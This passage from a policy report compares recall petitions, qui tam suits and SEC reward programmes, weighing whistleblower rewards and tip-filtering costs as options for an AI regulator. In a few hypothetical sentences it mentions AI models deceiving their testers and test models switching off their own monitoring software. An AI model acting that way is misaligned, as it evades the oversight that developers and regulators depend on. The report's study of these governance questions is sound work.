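NHTSA's process has a firmer legal basis, because Congress wrote the deadline into a statute. Under *49 USC 30162*, any interested person may petition the agency to begin a proceeding on whether to order a recall. The petition must state the facts that make an order necessary. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny it. If the agency grants the petition, it must promptly open an investigation. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

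NHTSA's engineers carry out a technical review before the agency decides on a petition. Under *49 C.F.R. § 552.8* (1995), the agency may then also weigh its resources, its other priorities and its chance of winning in court, so it can turn down a petition that is probably correct. Readers of a published refusal can at least distinguish "we found no defect" from "we have more urgent work", which they cannot do with the Indian figures.

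Petitioners are unlikely to overturn a refusal in court. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not review NHTSA's denial of a petition about Ford vehicles, because the agency's freedom to consider its own resources left judges with no standard to apply. The statute doesn't require NHTSA to keep count of the petitions it grants, so anyone who wants a success rate has to calculate it from individual decisions.

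The same consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety, petitioned NHTSA in October 2009 about older Jeep SUVs with fuel tanks behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture them. Claims Journal (2014) reports that NHTSA took more than nine months to grant the petition, five months past the legal deadline, although it already had reports of 12 fires, nine injuries and one death. In June 2013 the agency asked the manufacturer, Chrysler, to recall about 2.7 million vehicles. Chrysler at first refused, then agreed to a smaller recall to fit trailer hitches that would protect the tanks in low-speed crashes. It maintained that the vehicles were no less safe than comparable ones.

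By the time of the recall, NHTSA's investigation had found 51 deaths in fires. The head of the Center for Auto Safety said that at least 31 people had died in fiery rear crashes since the group filed its petition. Answering the petition on time would not have saved all of them, because the investigation itself took almost three years. But a group with no inside access to Chrysler had started official scrutiny that ended in a recall.

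The missed deadline had no automatic consequence. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, told reporters that 120 days may be too short for a complex petition. She proposed longer deadlines, with cuts to the agency's funding or its administrator's salary if it misses them.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The NRC's procedure would suit the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk ratings well, because the complaint rested on specific facts and had an obvious remedy. Under similar rules, the group would have received an acceptance or a refusal with reasons within about 90 days, if the agency met its goal. California could create this duty to respond through ordinary legislation, without creating a new right to sue.

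The petition would need to go to someone with power to act on it. The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence and NHTSA can order a recall. In California the right recipient would be the attorney general, not the Office of Emergency Services, and in Europe it would be the AI Office.

A requirement to supply facts would work less well for AI than for nuclear power. People who petition the NRC can often use the agency's own inspection reports and the event reports plants must file, and car owners can describe a fire. Outsiders usually have no comparable evidence about an unreleased model, so a strict rule would prevent most of them from raising concerns about unreleased models, where scrutiny matters most. Hugging Face could have met the requirement in July 2026 because it had logs of the attack, and so could a group relying on a developer's published documents. Other people might need a lower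 threshold, such as facts that justify asking the company one written question.

India's practice of sending in fact-finders would help most with that problem. Some of it depends on a constitutional court. The Indian judges appointed commissioners without waiting for parliament's authorisation, gave orders to two governments at once, and could punish disobedience as contempt. An agency can't do this on its own initiative, and Article III prevents American federal courts from taking up a stranger's letter at all. But a legislature can authorise an agency to send an independent expert into a company to examine its records. The company could see the expert's report and dispute it, as Haryana could. The European Commission already has a similar power, though perhaps not over models still in testing.

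An AI regulator would also need to avoid the conflict of interest that petitioners complained of at the NRC. If the officials who accepted a developer's safety framework also judged complaints about it, they would have a reason to find nothing wrong. Having someone else review the complaints would cost little at the NRC's volume of about ten petitions a year. If tens of thousands of letters arrived, only a small share could get a separate review.

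Speed is a harder problem. The NRC's goals add up to 255 days, not counting the time for comments, while the Midas Project's second complaint covered three OpenAI releases in about four months. The NRC's separate process for urgent requests is a useful model, because staff decide whether to take immediate action before they decide whether the petition deserves a full review. A deadline in a statute, like NHTSA's, is also easier to enforce than an internal goal. If an agency misses a statutory deadline, an American court can order it to make a decision, provided the petitioner has standing, though the court can't tell the agency what to decide.

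## Do rewards bring forward insiders who would otherwise stay silent?

An insider at a frontier developer often has evidence that an outsider's petition would lack, such as test logs and internal messages. But she may risk a high salary, valuable shares and a career in a small industry if she reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation to reduce that risk, while a reward gives her something to gain from reporting.

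American law rewards informants in two main ways. In a qui tam case, the informant sues the company herself on the government's behalf. Under the SEC's programme, she gives the agency information and receives a share of any large enough penalty it collects.

### Qui tam, step by step

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because it suspected suppliers of cheating the Union Army. The act penalises anyone who knowingly submits to the federal government a false claim for payment. Congress strengthened it in 1986, and more than half of qui tam suits since then have concerned health care.

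Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, for operations it never performed. Her case would go through five steps:

1. She finds a lawyer, because the courts don't let her represent herself. Lawyers in these cases often work for a share of the winnings, so she has to convince one that the case is worth the time.
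2. They file the complaint in federal court under seal. The government gets a copy, but the hospital doesn't know the suit exists.
3. The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate, and a judge can extend that period for good cause.
4. The department decides whether to join the case. If it does, its lawyers take over and the nurse has a secondary role. If it declines, she can continue alone.
5. If the hospital loses, it owes up to three times the amount of the false claims, plus penalties. The nurse receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joined and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't.

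The seal lets investigators work before the hospital can interfere. It also delays when the nurse's employer learns what she has done. She may wait a long time for her reward. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, found that the median health care suit took 964 days, or more than two and a half years.

A qui tam informant can go ahead without the agency's help, but the government can still stop her, as a recent case about a vaccine trial shows. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) describes how Brook Jackson spent about two weeks in 2020 working for a contractor that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors, and then the Food and Drug Administration, that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. The contractor fired her the day she contacted the agency, saying she was not a "good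 fit".

Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021. The government at first declined to join, but later stepped in to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. No trial tested her allegations, so the outcome is poor evidence about whether she was right. It does show that an insider who challenges the testing of a product the government wants can't count on a qui tam suit to bring her allegations to trial.

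### Zafirov and the future of qui tam

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam, which lets private people sue for the United States, was unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer and related companies, accusing them of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. According to Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, the case went on for several years without the government's participation before the defendants challenged the law itself. The judge agreed with them that a person who brings such a suit is a federal officer, and nobody had appointed Zafirov as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

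The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the judges reasoned that a qui tam plaintiff, unlike an officer, does not hold a continuing position. Her role ends with her case, and nobody can take it over. She draws no salary and gets a single payment only if she succeeds.

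The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge. They rest on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants contend that qui tam plaintiffs use executive power without enough presidential control. The government's right to dismiss a suit like Jackson's helps answer that objection, but it also makes qui tam less useful to an insider whom the government would prefer to ignore.

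The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions, which let private people sue on the government's behalf, are constitutional. Every appeals court to rule on the question so far has upheld them. But Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that Justice Thomas wrote in 2023 of "substantial arguments" against qui tam, and that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett wanted the court to consider the question in a suitable case. A new federal qui tam statute for AI would face the same uncertainty. The SEC's programme avoids the problem because the agency brings every case itself, and state qui tam laws avoid it because the constitutional clauses at issue bind only the federal government.

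### The SEC's programme

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. The informant must provide original information voluntarily, which means before the agency asks her about the subject. Staff then decide whether to use it. She can't force an investigation or sue the company in the agency's place.

An informant whose information leads to a successful SEC case with sanctions of more than $1 million can apply for an award of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the commission pays more for significant information and for continuing help, such as identifying witnesses or explaining complicated transactions. It pays less if the informant took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the commission presumes that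 the informant should get the full 30 percent, unless either of those reasons for paying less applies.

In the 2025 fiscal year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. One person whose award was approved had helped staff understand complex transactions and saved them considerable time, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the wrongdoers. An informant may go unpaid because staff ignore her, lose the case, win a penalty too small to qualify for an award or fail to collect it, and she can't control any of these.

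A tip takes much less work than a lawsuit, and an informant with a lawyer can submit one anonymously. If she wants to keep her job, anonymity can matter more to her than control over the case.

### When is it worth reporting?

Economists describe the choice with a simple inequality. An insider will report if

*p × s × F + m > c*

where:

- *p* is the chance that her report leads to a sanction;
- *s* is her share of it;
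- *F* is the size of the sanction;
- *m* is the value she places on doing the right thing;
- *c* is the personal cost of reporting, including lost pay, legal fees and stress.

Leder-Luis uses almost the same condition for Medicare fraud, but without a separate term for conscience. In that model, a whistleblower and her lawyer sue when the probability of winning, multiplied by their share of the expected recovery, exceeds their costs.

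California pays no rewards under SB 53. If the state gave informants 20 percent of the penalty, and a report had a 20 percent chance of leading to the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected reward would be $40,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × $1 million).

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. At the same share and odds, the sanction would have to be $50 million for the expected reward to match that sum.

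| Sanction | Expected reward at a 20% share and a 20% chance |
|---|---|
| $1 million: California's maximum for one violation | $40,000 |
| $3 million: New York's maximum for a repeat violation, from 2027 | $120,000 |
| $12 million: the most OpenAI might owe if a court counted every risk rating the Midas Project found missing | $480,000 |
| $50 million | $2 million |

The 20 percent chance is an assumption, but better odds would not change the result much. Even if a report were certain to bring California's maximum penalty of $1 million and the informant received 30 percent, she would get $300,000. An SEC-style programme would pay her nothing for a single violation, because the sanction has to exceed $1 million.

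Kokotajlo's case is extreme. He was protecting his freedom to criticise OpenAI, not reporting a violation to the state, and the company later dropped the terms. SB 53's ban on retaliation has since lowered *c* for covered employees. A contractor with no equity might also find $40,000 attractive. But senior researchers, who are likely to know the most, usually have the most to lose. The inequality also gives a one-in-five chance of $200,000 the same value as $40,000 in cash, though most people with a mortgage would prefer the cash.

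In October, the Justice Department (2026) addressed the uncertainty and delay with a new programme for informants on health care and government benefits fraud. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or the end of appeals. The informant can still qualify for a larger reward later. A prompt payment of that size might persuade a billing clerk, but it is too small to make much difference to someone with millions of dollars in shares.

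### Do rewards produce more reports?

The first good evidence came from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It used roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

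Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to qui tam rewards, which health care employees are more likely to qualify for because the government pays for a great deal of health care. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences between industries.

Health care may differ from other industries in ways that the study's adjustments missed. For example, a hospital that bills for treatment it never gave may need many staff to go along with it, which creates more potential witnesses. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed, and the accused companies settled without a court finding that they had done anything wrong. The study may also understate what employees contribute, because an employee who secretly tipped off a journalist would count as a media discovery.

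Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002, after Enron collapsed, had increased employees' role in exposing fraud. Their data covered only about two years under the new rules, so they might have missed a slower effect. The finding is relevant to SB 53, which also offers protection without payment.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) isolates the effect of money better. American appeals courts sometimes interpret the False Claims Act differently, and three of their decisions made qui tam suits more valuable to whistleblowers in some parts of the country. The paper uses more than 5,000 suits filed from 1994 to 2012 to compare the affected districts with the rest, before and after each decision.

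The number of suits rose by 6.9 percent where rewards had become more valuable. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case and joined a slightly larger share of cases, and settlements became a little more common. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with bad cases, the department would probably have dismissed those cases faster and joined fewer of them.

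Nguyen and Perez (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Privatizing Plaintiffs*. They studied state versions of the False Claims Act, which can greatly increase rewards in cases about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The federal government and the states share Medicaid's costs. In a state where each pays half, a whistleblower who gets 20 percent of only the federal money recovered receives 10 percent of the total. If the state passes its own reward law, she receives 20 percent of the total.

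Even an increase of that size did not lead to more suits. Nguyen and Perez concluded that potential whistleblowers were held back by the difficulty of identifying and pursuing a case, and that more money did not solve that problem. They also found that state fraud units brought fewer civil cases where the incentives for private suits were higher. A government that expects informants to do its work could therefore end up with less enforcement.

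The two studies' results may conflict because Nguyen and Perez could see only cases that a court had unsealed, and because many hospital workers may not have heard about a change in state law. Even the more favourable study found a fairly small increase. Both studies looked at places where informants could already earn a reward, whereas legislators regulating AI would be choosing whether to offer one at all. The comparison between health care and other industries is closer to that choice, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

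Nguyen and Perez's explanation may apply strongly to AI. A researcher who sees a model deceive its testers might have no idea whether the company has broken a law, and offering her a larger reward would not change that.

### What reporting costs

Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers after they sued. More than a third said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, and only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation by the company. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, finding new work took about a year or less on average. About half of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

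Over the longer term, whistleblowers' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than similar colleagues'. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee, and concluded that it covered the loss. Their measure of income is crude because it uses the typical income in a person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing.

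Rewards also vary enormously around the average. In Leder-Luis's data, only 35.7 percent of health care suits recovered any money, so most whistleblowers got nothing. In successful cases, the median payment to a whistleblower was $250,000, but the average works out at about $3.6 million because a few people received very large sums.

The figures are hard to apply to AI companies, where an employee's shares can be worth many times $140,000. Frontier developers are also few, so a researcher who becomes unwelcome at one may struggle to find equivalent work at another, whereas a hospital nurse has far more potential employers.

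### Preventing violations before anyone reports them

A reward programme could be valuable even if it produced few extra reports, because companies might behave better if they thought an employee could profit from exposing them. Leder-Luis tested this with four groups of Medicare cases, involving dozens of lawsuits and hundreds of defendants. For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits, using other types of care whose costs had risen in a similar pattern.

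The four groups of cases produced $1.9 billion in settlements. In the five years after whistleblowers filed them, Medicare spent an estimated $18.9 billion less on the kinds of treatment the whistleblowers had identified. Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on all such litigation in 2018. Even if the savings estimate is several times too high, the government gained far more than it spent.

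But these were among the largest successful cases and accounted for about 7 percent of the money whistleblowers had recovered in health care. A typical suit would probably achieve much less. Leder-Luis measured the effect of particular lawsuits and did not compare the American system with one that had no rewards.

The accounting scholars Philip Berger and Heemin Lee looked for a similar effect on accounting fraud. The SEC programme gave employees of listed companies a new reason to report, but some companies already faced a comparable threat under state false claims laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of fraud fell at companies newly exposed to rewards, relative to companies where the rewards changed less. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes related work by Lee that also found rewards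 can help deter fraud. Researchers cannot observe undetected fraud directly, so these studies rely on frauds that come to light or on warning signs in company accounts.

Medicare fraud and accounting fraud leave records that investigators can check years later. An AI company might not keep the logs needed to confirm an informant's account, and unless the law requires it to keep them, it could keep fewer for fear of being reported.

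### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The studies of rewards mostly concern fraud. Beri and Baker (2026) studied a wider range of wrongdoing in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to learn what such an office would need. They drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and fraud was the most common subject, followed by safety violations.

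At least 87 percent of the thirty whistleblowers had an apparent moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases. That figure probably understates how much money could motivate whistleblowers, since only four of the thirty used a procedure that could have paid them. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, a range given because the sources did not settle whether some of them had.

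Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased because it includes only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known. It would leave out an engineer who decided that reporting was too risky, or one who quietly accepted an SEC award. If the people who report without being paid are those with strong consciences, a study of unpaid whistleblowers will find that many acted on conscience. It can't show how many of their silent colleagues would have spoken for $1 million. Thirty cases are also too few to support precise percentages.

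The most useful result may be that in at least 40 percent of the cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. That doubt lowers *p*, and it probably lowers *m* too, because sending a warning that nobody reads brings little moral satisfaction. A duty to answer could therefore make reporting more attractive, even without a payment.

### The Hyundai engineer

A case from the car industry is closer to AI than most fraud cases, because it depended on an engineer's judgement about a safety risk. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, who had worked for Hyundai in South Korea for more than two decades, took internal company documents to NHTSA, the American car safety agency. He told the agency that Hyundai was doing too little about a fault that could make some of its engines fail on the road. Hyundai fired him later that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

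NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled about 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given the agency inaccurate information. In November 2020 the companies accepted civil penalties of $210 million. They paid $81 million in cash, and the rest was required spending on safety and penalties due only if they broke the agreement. A year later the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million, or 30 percent of the cash. It was the first award under a 2015 law that lets NHTSA pay informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million.

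Outsiders could see that some engines were failing, but Kim could show what the company knew about the fault and when. An insider at an AI company might do the same with a record of test results that managers had seen and disregarded.

His case is weaker evidence that rewards motivate people. The law was less than a year old when he approached NHTSA, and the agency had never paid anyone, so he could hardly have counted on an award. He also waited five years for the money after losing his job. The award could motivate later informants more than it motivated him, because engineers at other car companies now know that NHTSA pays.

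### Does money crowd out conscience?

Some critics fear that payment weakens the motive it is supposed to support. An engineer who would report a danger out of duty might hesitate if her colleagues would assume she did it for the money. In the inequality, a reward adds *p × s × F* but might reduce *m*. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, but the review found conflicting evidence on whether rewards weaken moral motives.

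Interviews with whistleblowers who stood to gain a reward suggest that financial and moral motives can coexist. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with 26 people involved in major cases. According to Beri and Baker's summary, the interviewees' leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although all of them had filed suits that could make them rich. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, so this is only modest support.

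Crowding out is most dangerous when rewards are small. If an offer worth $40,000 weakened a researcher's moral motive to speak by the equivalent of $50,000, she would be less willing to speak than if she had been offered nothing. An offer worth $2 million would easily outweigh the same loss. A legislature that gave informants a share of SB 53's present penalties might therefore take on the disadvantages of paying people without gaining much.

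### Does it bypass the company?

Businesses object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, argues that qui tam undermines companies' own compliance programmes. It proposes limiting a whistleblower's share to 10 percent if she sues without first using the internal reporting system, and capping all qui tam awards at $15 million.

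The concern is reasonable for AI because a developer can stop a dangerous test within minutes, while a regulator might take weeks to understand it. If the prospect of a reward led the engineer with the misbehaving models to call a lawyer before telling her manager, the models could keep running in the meantime.

Dey and colleagues found that when rewards became more valuable, the proportion of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem internally did not fall. An earlier version of their research, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), put that proportion at about half. It also found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were less likely to investigate.

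Employees who complained internally rarely got far. According to their lawsuits, the company opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent. These figures don't represent companies in general, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem usually has no reason to sue. But they suggest that many of those who sued had good reason to give up on their employer.

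The rules of a reward programme can also protect internal reporting. The SEC may increase an award if the informant used the company's internal reporting system. The 2015 car safety law is stricter. It generally denies an award to someone who did not use an internal channel that protects employees from retaliation, unless they reasonably expected retaliation anyway or had another good reason. Either rule could work with the anonymous channels that SB 53 already requires large developers to run.

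An informant could also earn more by letting a violation grow, because most awards are a percentage of the sanction, and sanctions often increase with the damage. The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in the 2025 fiscal year. In qui tam cases, only the first person to file can pursue a claim, so anyone who waits may lose the claim to a colleague. But if an AI danger might become a disaster within days, even a short delay could be too long, and penalizing the informant afterwards would not help.

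### Dangers that break no law

Every reward in these programmes is a share of a sanction, and an authority can impose a sanction only if somebody has broken a rule. If a danger is legal, *F* is zero, so the reward is zero whatever the informant's percentage.

A related weakness of the False Claims Act, according to Leder-Luis, is that the government's recovery depends on how much fraud has already taken place, while much of the public benefit comes from preventing future fraud. A whistleblower who stops a scheme early saves the government a great deal but earns little. A researcher who reports an AI model before it hurts anyone may prevent an enormous loss and earn nothing, because there would be no damages to share.

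Existing programmes would cover a few AI dangers indirectly. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about its safety tests, an employee might have a case under the False Claims Act. If the developer misled investors about the tests, the employee could report it to the SEC. In both cases, the reward would depend on who had paid the company and what it had told them. Two engineers could report the same dangerous behaviour in two similar models, and perhaps only the one whose employer had a government contract would be paid.

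Kim's report could earn a reward because American car safety law requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect to notify NHTSA and recall the vehicles, even if no specific technical standard covers the faulty part. Hyundai and Kia paid penalties because the agency found they had been slow to do so. SB 53 has no general duty of this kind.

A reward programme tied to SB 53 would pay the engineer whose test models keep switching off their monitoring software only if her employer had also violated the law, for example by concealing a reportable incident or breaking a promise in its framework. If the framework did not cover monitoring during tests, and the behaviour did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, she would have no violation to report and could not be paid, however dangerous the models were.

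## How many reports are false or useless, and what does filtering them cost?

A reporting channel that pays well, or that anyone can use easily, will attract reports that lead nowhere. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Most of the other informants were probably not lying, because a report can fail in four ways:

- **It is a lie.** A dismissed employee wants revenge, or a rival wants regulators to slow a competitor down.
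- **It is an honest mistake.** An engineer reports that a model switched off its monitoring, when a colleague had done it for maintenance.
- **It is true but trivial.** A developer published a required document two days late.
- **It went to the wrong place.** The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk ratings would have failed this way if the group had sent it to California's incident portal.

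Each kind of false or useless report needs a different response. Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes, and some mistaken reports are worth receiving. An engineer with a reasonable suspicion may have no way to check it, while an investigator with the right logs could settle it in an afternoon. A misdirected report does little harm if the recipient forwards it.

People also disagree about what is trivial. Goldberg and Hansen describe a woman who filed more than 600 lawsuits in five years over hotel websites that broke disability rules, without meaning to stay at any of the hotels. They consider this abuse, but a traveller who uses a wheelchair might be glad that somebody checked the websites.

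### A worked example

Suppose an AI regulator receives 25,000 tips a year and 1 percent of them are sound, meaning true, serious and within the regulator's powers. Staff screen each tip and pass 90 percent of the sound ones to investigators, along with 5 percent of the rest.

That leaves investigators with about 1,460 tips, of which 225, or 15 percent, are sound. The filter has removed 94 percent of the tips, including 25 sound ones.

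Now suppose the legislature introduces a reward. The number of sound tips doubles because more insiders come forward, and the number of unsound tips triples because the money also attracts people with weak claims.

| | No reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 25,000 | 74,750 |
| Sound tips received | 250 | 500 |
| Sound tips that reach investigators | 225 | 450 |
| Other tips that reach investigators | about 1,240 | about 3,710 |
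| Cases to investigate | about 1,460 | about 4,160 |
| Share of cases that are sound | 15% | 11% |
| Sound tips lost in the filter | 25 | 50 |

With the reward, the regulator finds twice as many real dangers, but its caseload nearly triples. If it hired no extra staff and investigated 1,460 of the 4,160 cases at random, it would reach about 158 sound tips, fewer than before the reward. To find as many dangers as before, it would have to investigate about 42 percent more cases.

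If a first look at a report takes half an hour, an investigation takes 40 hours and an employee works 1,800 hours a year, the regulator needs 39 people without the reward and 113 with it. At $200,000 each, the extra 74 people would cost about $15 million a year, which is a lot for a small office. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, so the money would be well spent if the additional reports had a combined 1.5 percent chance each year of preventing one such loss.

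The assumption that worthless tips would triple is pessimistic, because the quality of qui tam cases did not appear to fall when rewards became more valuable.

A channel open only to insiders would have a much smaller problem. If it received 200 reports a year and a fifth were sound, four or five people could investigate every report, so the regulator would not need a filter.

### Two people and 14,000 tips

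The invented total of 25,000 is close to a real one. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists 24,980 whistleblower tips. More than 14,000 of them came from two people, who together averaged about 38 a day.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | Not given | Not given |
| 2022 | 12,322 | Not given | Not given |
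| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | More than 14,000 | Fewer than 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

In a letter to Senator Grassley, the SEC (2024) described the public's participation in 2023 as unprecedented, with nearly 50 percent more tips than the previous record. The two prolific filers' tips that year outnumbered the increase. Excluding their tips, the total fell slightly in 2024 and then grew by more than a third in 2025, a rise that barely shows in the headline figures.

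Someone who files many reports is fairly easy to manage, since staff can group reports by sender. The greater danger is that legislators will misread the inflated totals, either as a surge of public concern or as proof that most reports from the public are useless.

The SEC made one award for roughly every 530 tips in 2024, but that ratio is a poor measure of how many tips were sound. Awards often come years after the tip, and only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Platt (2023) points out in *Going Dark(er)* that investigators use many tips in cases that never lead to an award. The SEC does not disclose how often the office that screens tips refers them for investigation, so outsiders can't work out what share was useful.

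The informants the SEC paid are better documented. Of the 47 it paid in 2024, 27 caused it to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 helped with one already open. About 38 percent were outsiders, such as investors and competitors, whom a rule admitting only insiders would have excluded. Such a rule would probably exclude fewer informants for an AI regulator, because outsiders can often study a financial company's public accounts and trades, while hardly anyone outside an AI developer can study its unreleased models.

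According to the SEC's letter to Grassley, in April 2024 the office had 22 permanent attorneys, three accountants, three market surveillance specialists and two analysts to sift reports. It had processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals from all sources in the previous fiscal year. If those 30 people had done nothing else, each would have handled between five and six every working day.

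At that pace some sound reports will get lost. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* describes a person who was denied an award because staff had never opened a tip relevant to a continuing investigation. The site campaigns for whistleblowers, and one case can't show how often this happens. But few such cases would become public, because an unopened tip leaves little trace.

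### How the government screens qui tam cases

Lawyers who are paid from the winnings turn away many weak qui tam claims before the government sees them. The Justice Department has historically joined between a fifth and a quarter of the cases that whistleblowers file.

A case can still be valuable when the department declines to join it. According to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), cases that the government declined to join produced more than $2.2 billion that fiscal year. The law firm Vinson & Elkins puts this at about 40 percent of all qui tam recoveries. The share depends unusually heavily on a few large cases, including a $1.64 billion judgment against a Johnson & Johnson company over its marketing of HIV drugs, and Covington notes that judgments worth more than $2.8 billion were still on appeal. Even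 so, the public would have lost some very large claims if the department's decision not to join had ended these cases.

The number of False Claims Act cases filed by whistleblowers rose from 660 in 2022 to 980 in 2024 and a record 1,297 in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers had filed more than 780 in the 2026 fiscal year by April, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

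*Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report*, by the law firm Wiley, attributes part of the increase to outsiders who have brought numerous cases using public data on who received government funds and loans, including pandemic relief. They look for recipients who appear not to have qualified. A mismatch may be a sign of fraud or a typing error in the data. The law firm Sidley reports that Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, also linked the rise to data mining, by both the department and whistleblowers. The department encourages the practice, so it evidently thinks the useful cases justify the extra work.

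The DOJ has also become more willing to dismiss cases over the whistleblower's objection. Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(A) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports that, by Jenny's figures, the department has used this power 25 times, compared with about six times a year under the previous administration. That number is still small compared with 1,297 new cases, although the dismissed cases may have begun years earlier.

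Senator Grassley, who wrote the 1986 qui tam amendments, argues in a letter to the department that an agency might oppose a good case because it is embarrassed to have missed the fraud (Grassley, 2026). He had earlier complained about a case that officials stopped after nine years. Dismissing a case late is an expensive way to filter, because the whistleblower and the company have already paid for most of the litigation. It also lowers the expected reward for the next insider, who can't be sure that a strong case will survive.

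### When a machine writes the report

Until recently, writing a detailed report took enough effort to discourage many people who had nothing useful to report. Language models have removed most of that effort, and software maintainers were among the first to notice.

cURL is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 its maintainers paid people who found security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15 percent of submissions had once described a real vulnerability, but that fewer than 5 percent did in 2025. Many of the new ones were fluent, technical and wrong, and showed signs that a language model had written them. Checking a single report could occupy three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours each. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, in the hope of removing the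 incentive to send rubbish.

The scheme had also led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for a little over $100,000. AI-assisted reports could be useful too. In 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, used AI tools to examine cURL's code and sent Stenberg a list of possible flaws that he understood and had checked, which led to dozens of fixes.

Models have since become much better at finding real flaws, so the cURL figures may already exaggerate how many AI-assisted reports are worthless. But fewer worthless reports would not necessarily mean less work for a regulator. It can reject an obviously invented report in minutes, but a plausible account of how a developer's published test results might hide a danger could take days to assess, and one person could generate hundreds of such accounts.

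An AI regulator would be an obvious target for AI-written reports, because the people most interested in reporting to it tend to be skilled users of AI. The regulator could also use models to sort the reports. But a model that learned from past decisions might reject a report of an unfamiliar danger because no earlier report resembled it. In the worked example, the regulator needs to know whether the sorting model rejects more than 25 sound tips, and it can't learn that from a fall in the caseload.

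### Two reversals

California and Colombia both opened their courts to people suing in the public interest, and both later pulled back. In each, the main problem was minor or repetitive claims rather than invented ones.

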